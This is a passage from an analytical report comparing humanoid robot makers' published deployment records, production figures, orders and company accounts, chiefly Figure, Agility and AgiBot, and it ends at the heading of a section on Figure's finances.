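The possibility that UPS will use Figure's robots has attracted more attention than the Catalyst agreement, though there is less evidence for it. Reports of talks between the two companies circulated in 2025. Mike Kalil's 2026 blog post *Figure AI Investors Claim UPS Ready to Place Massive Humanoid Robot Order* dates the first reported discussions to as early as 2023. Talks are plausible because parcel sorting is a large part of UPS's work, but they require little commitment, and big logistics companies talk to many robot makers.

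The claim of a large order comes from Figure's investors. One of them, Fernando Varela, wrote on X that "the UPS deal is just the tip of the iceberg" and that more announcements would follow that year. According to Kalil, investors were saying that UPS wanted tens of thousands of robots. Investors have a reason to spread such news, though they may also hear things before the public does. Neither UPS nor Figure appears to have announced an order by early December 2026.

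Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, shared footage of a Figure 03 sorting packages at a logistics facility that he didn't name. He repeatedly tried to trip up the robot, and it kept working. This tests robustness slightly better than watching a robot work undisturbed, but Salesforce is another investor in Figure, and the footage doesn't connect the site with UPS.

Adcock announced in 2025 that Figure had signed a second commercial customer, which he called "one of the biggest U.S. companies". OODA Loop's *US firm unveils plan for 100,000-strong humanoid robot army to counter China* reported that the deal might let Figure ship 100,000 robots over the following four years, and that people immediately speculated that the customer was a large retailer or technology company. Kalil calls the customer a major logistics company. UPS, FedEx or Amazon would fit both Adcock's and Kalil's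 descriptions. Catalyst hardly would, and its agreement came much later.

The number 100,000 has also changed meaning as people have repeated it. OODA Loop uses it for the robots Figure might ship over four years, Kalil for the robots one customer could need by 2029, and Automotive Logistics for Figure's production ambitions, also over four years. None of these is an order, which would commit a customer to a quantity, a price and a delivery date. Figure has announced none of the three. With 1,000 Figure 03s built by November 2026, as Koetsier reported, the company would have to make more than 2,500 a month to reach 100,000 by the end of 2029.

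Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), published on 30 September, lists a "first logistics deployment" among the achievements of the older model. Figure doesn't identify the customer or the place. The deployment might have been at the unnamed company's site, or the phrase might refer to Figure's own sorting demonstrations. No customer has confirmed that Figure's robots sorted packages for it, so there are only hints that they have done this work for someone else.

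*Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*, on humanoid.guide, summarises a July review by Technology.org that found real industrial use at only a few named sites and treated a claim of 10,000 Figure deployments as unsupported. Figure could not have had 10,000 of its current robots at work in July, because it didn't build the 1,000th until autumn. The review still ranked Figure's documented record above that of Tesla's Optimus.

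Most of Figure's robots probably aren't at customers' sites. In a podcast interview published on 16 November, Adcock said that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. That is close to the number of Figure 03s the company had built by then. Some may be doing useful work there, since Figure planned to put its robots on its own production line in 2026, but Figure can use its own robots without having to show that they are worth what a customer would pay.

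### Figure 04 and the home

Figure's next robot may soon make the current one obsolete. Adcock calls Figure 04 "the iPhone 1 version of humanoids". Its new hand has more actuators (the motors that move the joints) than an entire earlier robot, and can track the position of its fingertips to within about a millimetre. The new hand could reduce the missed grasps seen on the livestream, unless the cameras or the software caused them. By early December Adcock had given no date for showing the robot in public.

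Figure 02 shows how quickly these machines become outdated. Figure unveiled it in 2024, ended its work at BMW in 2025 and had scrapped nearly all of the fleet by September 2026. The company said that maintaining the old robots no longer made sense as the number of Figure 03s grew, and that taking them apart would have delayed Figure 04. Instead, it trained some of them to jump into molten steel at a foundry in Finland for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger. A customer that had bought Figure 02 expecting three years of work might have been unable to get spare parts after two. If Figure rents its robots out instead, it has to recover the cost of each one before the next model replaces it.

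Figure's largest ambition is to put robots in homes, and its schedule has already slipped at least once. New Atlas' *Figure's humanoid robots will take on your household chores this year* (2025) reported that the company would begin alpha testing (the first trials of an unfinished product) in homes later that year. Detailed results did not come until September 2026. They showed that Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its trials in 30 rented homes. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) described those results as progress but also noted a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work.

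In the November interview Adcock said he hoped that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", which would be by about May 2027, but he added that he couldn't promise it. The September results suggest that the robots have far to go. If each chore succeeds 56% of the time, independently of the others, a robot would complete a session of five chores without a failure only about once in 18 sessions. To do so nine times out of ten, it would need a success rate of 98% per chore. A robot that noticed its failures and tried again could manage with a lower rate, as long as it hadn't broken anything.

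Adcock says data and computing power are the main constraints on bringing robots to every home. In September Figure agreed to rent $3.5 billion worth of computing from the British company Nscale. That capacity starts to arrive only in the second half of 2027, after the date he hopes to meet, so Figure will have to improve the robots before then with what it already has.

He expects sales to consumers to begin only once Figure has proved that the robots are safe and reliable, and thinks households will probably lease them. Safety is already in dispute. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no trial has tested either account. Warehouses can separate robots from workers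 with a fence or a marked zone, which a family with small children can't do in its kitchen. A good safety record at BMW or in Reno would therefore be only partial evidence that the robots are safe in homes.

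## What rival makers' robots have done at work

When someone at an event in San Francisco asked Jonathan Hurst about Figure's livestream, the Agility co-founder replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He was referring to the work of Agility's robot, Digit, for customers including GXO, Schaeffler and Amazon, according to Humanoid Guide.

### What Digit was doing two years earlier

In May 2024 GXO was trying out Digit at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, and the next month it signed a multi-year agreement. In July Fortune (2024) reported that Digit was putting totes onto conveyors and already earning Agility monthly revenue, so Hurst's date is about right for GXO. Unlike Figure's robots on the livestream, Digit was handling a customer's goods in a working warehouse.

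Schaeffler and Amazon support his claim less well. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, announced its plans for Digit on Business Wire later in 2024. Digit has worked daily eight-hour shifts at Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, only since early 2025, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker* (2026). Amazon announced in 2023 that it would test Digit on empty totes, not that it would use the robot routinely. Both companies are also investors in Agility, so their interest is weaker evidence of demand than GXO's.

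Hurst's reply is also a poor answer to the 200 hours of work viewers had watched, done at a package every three seconds. He offered no run of comparable length. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that nobody has published how many totes a Digit moves per hour. Without that number, outsiders can't compare the two robots' pace.

### Why totes are a different job

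At Flowery Branch, a wheeled mobile robot brings a tote, and Digit lifts it off and sets it on a conveyor. Agility's fleet software, Arc, coordinates the handover. The tote is rigid and stands upright, and Digit doesn't have to search it for a label or turn it over, so the job lacks most of what makes Figure's task difficult. Digit's grippers would probably struggle with a flat envelope.

Moving totes is harder in other ways. The robot has to keep its balance while holding a load in front of it, and if it falls or drops the tote, it may spill many items instead of one. Digit also has to work with other machines and has nothing to do when a mobile robot is late, while Figure's robots had no other equipment to wait for. A buyer can't infer from either robot's record how well it would do the other's job.

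Agility told MoveTheNeedle.news that its Digit robots at customers' sites have operated inside safeguarded work cells, which separate them from employees. The next model, Digit 5, should be able to work closer to people, but early customers won't get it until the first half of 2027.

Digit 5 will also deal with charging differently from Figure 03. Agility is aiming for 90 minutes of work followed by a nine-minute recharge:

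90 ÷ (90 + 9) = 91% of the time at work

That is nearly 22 hours a day. If Digit achieves this, one robot could almost cover a workstation that took three Figure robots on the livestream, although something else would have to take over for nine minutes every hour and a half.

### How much Digit has moved

GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch since June 2024. It repeated that total in October 2026, when it announced that Digit would also go to warehouses in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, in early 2027. Agility's slides from the same month list three robots at GXO.

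There were about 610 weekdays between June 2024 and October 2026, so 100,000 totes is roughly 165 per weekday for the whole site. If three Digits had worked an eight-hour shift every weekday, each would have moved one tote about every nine minutes. Figure's robots made 100,000 placements in the first 81 hours of the livestream.

Digit is surely faster than that when it has a tote in front of it. New Market Pitch had already given the same total in mid-2026, so the count is probably out of date. The site may also have started with fewer than three robots, and they may have worked short hours or waited for other machines. But even if they had needed only one year to reach 100,000 totes, the site would have averaged under 400 per weekday. Digit has worked at GXO for a long time, but on a small scale.

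Agility also reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task", which excludes any time the robot was not working. At that rate, something went wrong with about 2,000 of the 100,000 totes, and neither company says how many of those a person had to deal with.

In June 2026, Agility reported more than 65,000 hours of operation across all its customer programmes. By then, three robots at GXO and eight at Schaeffler, each working one shift per weekday, would have logged about 36,000 hours. The rest must come from longer shifts, other sites or work that isn't routine production. Agility's sales model assumes that a single Digit will work about 31,000 hours over five years, at 120 hours a week, according to Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), so the total for all its robots is about what two would work in five years at that rate.

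The number of robots at each customer is in single digits, and sources sometimes disagree on it. Schaeffler said in July 2026 that it had three, while Agility's October slides list eight. Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada agreed to rent seven after a pilot, and the press reported in April that three of them were being installed. Mercado Libre, a Latin American online retailer, has signed an agreement for a site in San Antonio, Texas. In June 2026 The Robot Report still described Digit as being in "commercial trials", which is fair for most of these customers but too cautious for GXO.

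BMW has vouched for Figure 02's work there, and Schaeffler has confirmed its three robots. Nexithon Technologies overlooks both when it calls Flowery Branch the only customer-confirmed deployment in the public record. GXO's confirmation of Flowery Branch is still stronger evidence than either, because GXO rents the robots for routine work, gives a total and has now ordered more. But its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, told Forbes that GXO had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one to be a couple of years away. The repeat order therefore shows that GXO believes the robots will become worthwhile.

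### AgiBot's livestreams from a working factory

AgiBot broadcast an eight-hour shift in mid-April 2026, a month before Figure did. One robot, an AgiBot G2, did real production work at a tablet factory in Nanchang, in south-eastern China, owned by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. It took tablets off a moving conveyor, put them into test fixtures and separated the good ones from the bad, according to Yi's *Rare marathon livestream proves China's smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The G2 has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, so the shift tested a humanoid's arms and software but not its legs.

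The published results are not entirely consistent. Each operation took 18 to 20 seconds, yet the robot reportedly handled 310 tablets an hour, or one every 11.6 seconds. It may have moved more than one tablet per operation. The reported success rate also varies, from over 99% on AgiBot's website to above 99.5% according to Yi and over 99.9% in AgiBot's April 2026 announcement. At 310 tablets an hour, a 99% success rate would mean about three errors an hour, and a 99.9% rate about one error every three hours.

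Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics division, vouched for the test: "This was a real line, real pace, real pressure." Li also said the robots had met all the key targets, but Longcheer helped develop the system and has reason to want it to look successful.

From 23 to 28 June AgiBot streamed eight G2s covering a whole section of the inspection line at the same factory. It had announced the broadcast on 5 June, two weeks after Figure's ended. AgiBot's summary of the livestream (2026) reports more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, a line output of 17,625 tablets and a success rate of 99.99%.

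64,828 tasks ÷ (64 hours × 8 robots) = 127 tasks per robot per hour

Each robot therefore had about 28 seconds per task, nearly ten times as long as Figure's robots took per package. The G2 can probably work faster than that, since the whole line produced about 275 tablets an hour, fewer than AgiBot credited to one G2 in April. The robots were probably waiting for the test machines much of the time.

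AgiBot's 99.99% success rate is far better than any Figure has published for sorting. It means six or seven failures in 64,828 tasks, while Adcock's goal of 90% for Figure's robots would allow nearly 6,500. But the tablets AgiBot's robots handled were easier to pick up, because they are identical and rigid and arrive one after another on a conveyor, while Figure's packages came in a heap and in many shapes. Putting the tablets down was harder than putting down packages, since a tablet has to fit into its fixture to within about a millimetre.

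Some reports exaggerated the June run. China Daily described it as around-the-clock work, but the robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., according to *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026). Six 11-hour days come to 66 hours, close to AgiBot's total of 64. Figure's robots ran about three times as long without a scheduled break, whereas AgiBot could have used the nights to repair and adjust its machines.

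Even so, AgiBot's livestream provided evidence that Figure's couldn't, because the G2s had to keep up with a production line that other people depended on. They had been working there since 16 March, so the June livestream showed an existing deployment rather than a special performance in a prepared room. 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that they needed no "continuous" human intervention, which leaves room for occasional help. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) notes that the public data don't fully show how long the robots took to recover from a fault or how many engineers supported them.

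AgiBot said in April that it would have 100 robots at Longcheer by the third quarter, but Gasgoo's overview, published in late November, mentions only eight. The overview also describes a plan to put dozens of G2s on smartphone test lines at Lens Technology. There are no operating results from those lines yet. Longcheer says retraining a G2 for a new tablet takes under four hours. If the robots learn Lens Technology's phones about as quickly, that will be good evidence that the skill transfers to another building. Neither Figure nor Agility has shown this for its main task.

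At Joyson, a maker of car safety parts, a G2 works on seat-belt components. Gasgoo reports that it averages 15.28 seconds per part, compared with 18 seconds for the line previously, with about 99% success. Nexithon Technologies reports an eight-hour trial there in which the robot completed 2,283 tasks without error, at 12.9 seconds per part. By the rule of three, that result puts the error rate below about 0.13%, with 95% confidence. The two accounts probably describe different stages of tuning, and Nexithon's better numbers come from a shorter test.

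### A rival at Figure's own task

Robot Era, a Beijing company, has done the work most similar to Figure's package sorting. Its robots handled about 100 parcels an hour when they started at a real logistics centre. After half a year of adjustments they reached 1,200, which Huxiu describes as the level of a skilled worker.

Robot Era's robots reached a final pace within 4% of the 1,250 packages an hour on Figure's livestream, and did so at a site built for commercial use. If a skilled worker handles 1,200 parcels an hour, each parcel takes three seconds, which supports Figure's assumption about how fast people sort over the one second implied by Epoch AI's estimate. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two jobs may require different handling.

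The robots' initial speed at a new site may matter more to Figure's customers than the speed they eventually reach. Robots that a company has developed in its own building could lose most of their speed when they have to work with a new chute, different lighting and unfamiliar parcels. At Sacra's estimated fee, a station with three rented robots that handled 100 items an hour would cost more than 4 cents per package, not including wages for anyone looking after it. Huxiu points out that no one has counted the engineers' time during Robot Era's half year of tuning. If the robots at Catalyst's warehouse in Reno are going through similar tuning, that would explain why Figure hasn't announced any results there.

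### Apollo, Optimus, Atlas and AEON

Apptronik's Apollo has little published work. In November 2026, GXO signed a letter of intent that could put up to 1,000 Apollos in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The first would arrive in late 2027. The two companies have tried the robot on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site and have completed a pilot in the United States. A robot that has attempted 50 tasks might be more useful to a warehouse than one that has mastered a single task, but without success rates, outsiders can't tell which tasks Apollo does well enough to be worth renting.

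GXO also has a rental agreement with Reflex Robotics, so it is comparing robots from at least three makers. It can see each robot's speed, stoppages and need for help under similar conditions. GXO is better placed than any other company to judge which humanoid works best, but it has little reason to share its findings with competitors.

Tesla is its own first customer for Optimus. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that the robot was still in research and development and was not doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. In June O'Brien still called it a prototype. Tesla can put Optimus to work without persuading a buyer, so even a large number of robots in its plants would be weak evidence that they save money.

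Boston Dynamics is in a similar position, since its owner, Hyundai, is also the intended user of Atlas. Hyundai announced in January 2026 that Atlas would begin sequencing parts at its plant near Savannah, Georgia, in 2028. Figure 03 started the same kind of task at BMW in June 2026. If Hyundai keeps to that schedule, Figure will have about two years of practice in a customer's plant before Atlas starts production work.

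BMW, which has not committed itself to Figure, has also been trying AEON, a wheeled humanoid made by the Swedish measurement company Hexagon, at its plant in Leipzig. It tested AEON there in December 2025 and planned a pilot from the summer of 2026, with work on high-voltage batteries and component production. BMW will be able to compare AEON with Figure's walking robot, which should help it judge how useful legs are on a flat factory floor.

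### UBTECH, Unitree and 1X

UBTECH aims its Walker robots at car and electronics factories. The best measure of their work is a running total on the order of 10,000 hours, which Huxiu reports without a breakdown by customer. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. At that rate, 10,000 hours of robot work would replace 3,000 to 5,000 hours of human work. Other makers could usefully disclose similar productivity figures, since total hours mean little without a rate of output.

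Research and education brought in nearly three-quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial users only about a tenth, according to its listing prospectus. Laboratories buy the robots to test their own software. Unitree can sell to them even if its robots never complete a shift, so its large sales aren't evidence for or against humanoids at work.

When 1X opened orders for Neo in October 2025, it said that one of its employees could remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned, so hours of use won't show how much Neo can do by itself. In December 2025, 1X agreed to make up to 10,000 robots available by 2030 to companies owned by EQT, an investment group that has also invested in 1X.

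### The records side by side

The table covers the deployments with enough published detail to compare, including Figure's longest.

| Robot | Customer and task | Robots | Best measure of work | Who vouches for it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | BMW, loading sheet metal | 2 | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Figure; BMW confirms the cars, not the hours | Accuracy, interventions |
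| Digit | GXO, moving totes | 3 | Over 100,000 totes | GXO and Agility | Hours, totes per hour, interventions |
| Digit | Schaeffler, factory work | 3 or 8 | Daily eight-hour shifts since early 2025 | Schaeffler confirms three robots | Output, errors, interventions |
| AgiBot G2 | Longcheer, testing tablets | 8 | 64,828 tasks in 64 hours, 99.99% successful | AgiBot; Longcheer hosted the run | Recovery time, engineers on hand |
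| AgiBot G2 | Joyson, seat-belt parts | Not stated | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error | Companies involved in the project | Results over a longer period |
| Robot Era | Logistics centre, handling parcels | Not stated | 1,200 items an hour | Robot Era | Errors, downtime, interventions |
| UBTECH Walker | Several factories | Not stated | About 10,000 hours | UBTECH | Output and errors by site |

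The most important omission from every row is the number of interventions. Without it, a buyer can't work out how many robots one attendant could look after. Huxiu similarly writes that no project has published its price, hours worked, human help and resulting savings together.

### AgiBot's proposed unit of robot work

AgiBot's Worken could replace some of these incompatible totals. It multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and their output relative to a person's. Peng Zhihui introduced it in Shanghai on 29 October 2026 and compared it with horsepower in the age of steam and the kilowatt-hour in the age of electricity, according to *机器人也有"考核标准"了 智元发布首个"工时KPI"Worken* (温, 2026). Unlike a kilowatt-hour, which is a fixed amount of energy, a Worken varies with the person the robot has to match.

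Figure's livestream shows how much this matters. One robot at a time worked for 200 hours, at 1,248 packages an hour. The score depends on the assumed human rate:

- against Gérard's average of 1,292 packages an hour, 200 × 1,248/1,292 = 193 Worken
- against the 3,600 an hour implied by Epoch AI's estimate, 200 × 1,248/3,600 = 69 Worken

The robots did the same work in both cases. The formula also has no separate term for errors. A maker could count only correctly placed packages as output, but the formula doesn't require this. Counting that way would lower Figure's score by a tenth if it only just met its accuracy goal.

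AgiBot has calculated the measure for several of its own sites, including the Longcheer factory and the Guangzhou metro, where robots direct passengers at security checks. 胡 reports that the highest score comes from a theme park run by the Chimelong group in Zhuhai, where 300 robots accumulated 33,480 Worken by entertaining visitors. That is about 112 per robot, equal to 14 eight-hour days of human work. The human standard for this job is unclear, since a dancing robot might attract more visitors than a dancing person while it is a novelty and fewer afterward.

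Worken also leaves out the staff who keep the robots running. At Chimelong, AgiBot began with one attendant per robot, later got to one for every three, and hoped to reach one for every ten by the end of 2026. If each robot did the work of one person, a ratio of one to three would cancel a third of the benefit. That ratio would be a bigger problem for package sorting, because Figure's station uses three robots. Each station would need its own attendant, and the robots would cost more per package than the person they replace. At one to ten, each attendant could cover three stations, and the robots would be cheaper than the person.

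A better measure would subtract the hours of human help from the robots' output, or at least report the two together. O'Shei still thinks AgiBot is putting the right pressure on the industry by drawing attention to shifts that robots complete by themselves.

For now, AgiBot uses Worken only internally. Wang Chuang, a senior executive, told reporters that customers might one day buy packages of Worken, much as they pay for AI software by the token. AgiBot has applied to register the name as a trademark, and a lawyer quoted by 胡 thought this could stop competitors from using it. Lu Jiwen, a Tsinghua University professor, had promoted a rival unit called the Woten earlier that month. Worken is unlikely to become a common standard if only AgiBot may use it, and customers who paid by the Worken would want an independent count.

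### What American and Chinese makers sell

American makers mostly seek large companies as customers and usually offer to rent them the robots. Agility's named customers are warehouse operators and manufacturers, Apptronik is working with GXO, and Figure has BMW and Catalyst. These customers can afford to experiment for years, and each has at most a few robots doing regular work. The main exception is 1X, which sells to households.

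Chinese makers sell to a much wider range of buyers. AgiBot supplies factories, shops, parks and research laboratories, and offers packages for jobs from guiding visitors to cleaning floors. It mostly sells its robots with maintenance and other services, but it also rents some out. Nexithon Technologies reports that Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, divides Chinese demand for humanoids in 2026 into about 50% for factories, 30% for government and private programmes and 20% for exhibitions and demonstrations.

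The half for factories may not all be doing factory work, since a factory can also buy a robot to test it, train it or show it to visitors. Alex Zhou, who founded the robotic-hand company LinkerBot, estimated that of about 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025, at most a few thousand were working, and that buyers had wanted most of the rest for entertainment. AgiBot's customers fit this pattern. The theme park took more than 300 of its robots and robot dogs at once, while the Longcheer line has eight.

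Entertainment is paid work, and it can teach a maker how to charge, repair and update hundreds of robots at once. But visitors forgive mistakes that would stop a production line, so a Chinese company's larger sales are weak evidence that its robots are better at industrial work than an American company's. AgiBot has published more about its robots' accuracy in industrial work at Longcheer and Joyson than any American maker has published about accuracy at a customer's site.

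### Where Figure leads and trails

Figure is strongest in the variety of objects its robots can handle at speed. Digit moves uniform totes and the G2 handles identical tablets, while Figure 03 handled a heap of boxes, envelopes and bags at 1,250 an hour. Only Robot Era reports a similar pace with parcels, and Figure's run was public. Figure also has a better industrial record than the argument over its BMW "fleet" might suggest. Its robots loaded nearly as many parts there in 11 months as Digit's published total of objects moved at GXO in more than two years.

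Figure is well behind Agility in warehouses, where it wants to sell its sorting robots. GXO rents Agility's Digit robots for routine work and has ordered more. No customer has yet confirmed that a Figure robot sorted a package for it. Figure is also behind AgiBot in showing that its robots can meet a customer's pace and accuracy at the same time. It could close much of that gap by publishing a month of results from Reno, including the hours, the packages, the scanning errors and every time a person had to step in.

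## Production figures, company accounts and investors' readings

Figure has published far more about how many robots it builds than about how many customers pay for.

A humanoid counts as built once it passes its final inspection, as shipped once it leaves for another site, and as sold or rented only when a customer pays for it. It counts as working when it does a job that somebody needs done, which excludes robots in laboratories, showrooms and storerooms. The numbers usually shrink from one stage to the next. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Agility had sold about 100 Digits by April 2025, at more than $100,000 each, but the three customers whose numbers are public (GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian plants) account for at most 18 robots.

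In August 2026 GXO said it had run 45 pilots of humanoids from several suppliers and had none formally in production, according to TMTPost's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*. By then Agility's Digit had been moving totes at GXO's Georgia warehouse for two years under a rental agreement. Agility calls that a commercial deployment, but GXO apparently still regards it as a trial.

Production is weak evidence of demand because a company with enough money from investors can keep building robots that nobody has ordered. It may have good reasons to do so, such as testing the factory, finding faults or collecting training data.

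### How many robots Figure builds

Figure makes its robots at BotQ, its factory in California. Figure's *Introducing Figure 03* put the first production line's initial capacity at up to 12,000 robots a year and set a goal of 100,000 over four years. By April 2026 the factory had built more than 350 Figure 03s, and the company said production had risen from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. The table converts Figure's stated numbers to weekly rates.

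| Statement | Date | Robots per week |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 in four years | October 2025 | 480 |
| Up to 12,000 a year | October 2025 | 230 |
| One an hour, around the clock | April 2026 | 168 |
| One an hour, in a 40-hour week | April 2026 | 40 |
| 60 to 70 a week | May 2026 | 60 to 70 |
| 1,000th robot built | November 2026 | At most 26 since mid-May, if the milestone was new |

The hourly rate is a cycle time, the interval between finished robots when the line is running properly. Figure's *Ramping Figure 03 Production* says only that the company "demonstrated" this cycle time. Weekly output also depends on how many hours the line runs, whether parts arrive and how many robots pass inspection. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that just over 80% of robots passed at the end of the line, so nearly one in five needed more work or had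 to be scrapped.

Adcock told Bloomberg in May that Figure was making 60 to 70 robots a week, which is consistent with one an hour if the line ran for about 65 hours a week. In the same interview, he also put annual output at "several thousand". That is fair as a projection, since the weekly rate would produce 3,100 to 3,600 robots in a year if nothing slowed the factory down.

Production may have slowed. Adcock gave the interview on 15 May, and 25 weeks later Koetsier reported the 1,000th Figure 03. At 60 to 70 robots a week, Figure would have added 1,500 to 1,750 by then, for a total of at least 1,850. If the 1,000th had only just left the line, the factory had made no more than 650 since the interview, well under half the pace Adcock described.

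The other possibility is that Figure passed 1,000 robots much earlier. If it had kept up its May pace, it would have done so around July, and Adcock could have been telling staff about it months later, in November. A slowdown seems somewhat more likely, because a company that had built nearly 2,000 robots would probably have announced the larger number. Slowing down would also have made sense because Figure 04 was already designed. Figure scrapped nearly all of its previous model within about two years of unveiling it, and every Figure 03 it builds without a customer could be scrapped too.

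### Where the robots are

Most of Figure's robots seem to be on its own campus, where Adcock counted well over a thousand in mid-November. That leaves few for anyone else unless total production was much higher than 1,000. BMW planned for only two, and the trials in rented homes needed 30 at most.

Figure explains that a larger fleet generates the data it needs to improve the software. This is plausible, but people now supply far more data than the robots could. By November the Index collection was growing by 81 minutes of video every second, according to Koetsier. A thousand robots recording around the clock would add just under 17 minutes every second. The robots' recordings are worth more per minute because they include touch readings and motor commands, and Figure also needs robots to test each new version of Helix. Still, it's hard to see why either purpose would require a thousand robots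 for most of the day, every day.

Some of the robots on Figure's campus may be in storage. Figure has not published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many are testing software, helping on the production line or switched off. But the number on campus is evidence against Adcock's statement in May that manufacturing capacity was one of the company's two biggest bottlenecks, along with data. A company that couldn't build robots fast enough for its customers wouldn't keep most of them on its own campus. By November he was naming data and computing power as the bottlenecks, which fits the evidence better.

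### What rivals have shipped, and what their customers have promised

Chinese makers have delivered far more robots than American makers. Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025, and AgiBot shipped its 15,000th robot in late June 2026. These totals are better evidence of demand than Figure's production count because they cover robots sold or shipped, not just built. They are weak evidence of industrial demand, however, because so many of the buyers were laboratories, parks and exhibition organisers.

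American makers have larger potential orders. GXO's letter of intent with Apptronik covers up to 1,000 robots, and 1X's agreement with EQT covers up to 10,000. Neither sets a minimum, so either customer could take very few. Figure has not published any orders.

Agility has the only large order with published terms. The order is for 1,000 robots of its next model, Digit 5, on a three-year rental contract, which the company values at more than $300 million.

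$300 million ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 36 months = about $8,300 per robot per month

That is close to the $8,500 a month that Agility uses as an example in its filings, so the order seems to be at roughly full price. But the order is conditional on Digit 5's performance, and all of it comes from one customer, which Agility has not identified, according to GeekWire. TMTPost reports, based on the prospectus, that the customer is a related party, meaning it has ties to Agility such as a large shareholding.

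The customer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares at a set price, and these vest as the customer deploys the robots. If announcing a big order raises the share price, the warrants could be worth a lot even if the robots save the customer little. An order from an unconnected warehouse operator that paid the full fee and received only the robots would be much clearer evidence of their value.

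### Agility's accounts

Agility went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private business to merge with. The SPAC, Churchill Capital Corp XI, held about $420 million, and its shareholders could ask for their money back however they voted on the merger. Rojas (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* that more than 84% of the votes were in favor, but only about $164 million stayed in. Investors withdrew the other 61% or so. Many people buy SPAC shares for the guaranteed refund and withdraw whatever the target, so the withdrawals don't only reflect investors' views of humanoids, but they are better evidence of confidence than the vote.

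Another $201 million came from a group led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and $100 million from a separate funding round, for a total of $465 million instead of the expected $620 million. The shares began trading on 5 November 2026 and closed that day at $11.51, while the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%. Four days later they were at $8.75, below the $10 share price used in the merger.

The merger filings gave outsiders their first proper look at an American humanoid maker's finances. The table combines numbers from TMTPost and Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026).

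| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.78 million | $174,000 |
| Revenue from selling robots | $1.55 million | None |
| Share of revenue from related parties | About 60% | About 70% |
| Net loss | $138 million | $362 million |
| Cash used | About $100 million | $86 million |

The loss for 2026 includes a large amount of share-based pay, which uses no cash. Revenue fell partly because about $500,000 of the $625,000 that Agility earned in the first half of 2025 came from a one-off sale of robots. Rental income was supposed to replace such sales, but there was very little of it. At $8,500 per robot per month, $174,000 would pay for 3.4 robots for half a year.

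Customers with no ties to Agility paid about 30% of that, or $52,000. GXO appears to be one of them, and Agility's October slides list three robots there. Even if GXO paid all of it for three robots over the six months, the fee would be only about $2,900 per robot per month, a third of the price Agility hopes to charge for Digit 5. GXO may have had fewer robots for part of that time, or Agility may have recorded some payments in another period. A low introductory price is the simpler explanation, and would mean two years of work at GXO don't yet show what a warehouse will pay for a humanoid.

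Agility's projections depend heavily on the higher price. The company expects a rented Digit to bring in roughly $500,000 over five years, with about half of that, or $50,000 a year, left after the robot's direct costs. Agility spent $111 million on operations in 2025.

$111 million ÷ $50,000 = 2,220 robots

Agility would need about that many robots on rent to cover the same spending, more than a hundred times the number at its three best-documented customers. It forecasts about 800 Digit 5s in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. The 1,000-robot order could account for all 800 in the first year, so a delay by one customer or one missed specification could leave Agility far short of that year's forecast. General sales of Digit 5 aren't due to start until the end of 2027.

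Agility warns investors that actual contracts, prices, timing and use of the robots could differ from its examples, and that widespread deployment will take years. At the rate it used cash in early 2026, the $465 million would last about two years and eight months, but building hundreds of robots to rent out will use up the money faster.

Crowe reports that Agility has deployed Digit at nine customer sites, whereas TMTPost says customers have committed to deploying it at nine sites. Amazon, an investor in Agility since 2022, is no longer testing the robot. An Agility spokesperson told GeekWire that the two companies had completed several pilots and would work together again once the next model was out.

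### Unitree's accounts

Unitree listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, in August 2026. It raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $905 million), and its shares finished their first day up 460%. They later fell far below their peak.

Unitree's humanoids brought in 868 million yuan (about $129 million) in 2025, more than 70 times Agility's total revenue. It sold 5,215 of them, at an average of about $25,000 each. Unitree has shown that it can make humanoids in quantity and find buyers for them, which Figure has yet to do. If industrial uses made up 9% of the year's humanoid revenue, as they did in the first nine months, they brought in about $12 million, still more than six times Agility's total revenue.

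That comparison makes Unitree look somewhat better than it should, because a monthly rental that continues for two years is evidence that the customer still wants the robot, while a one-off sale shows only that the customer wanted to try it. Unitree's accounts would be much more informative about useful work if the company reported how many industrial buyers bought again.

### Figure's money

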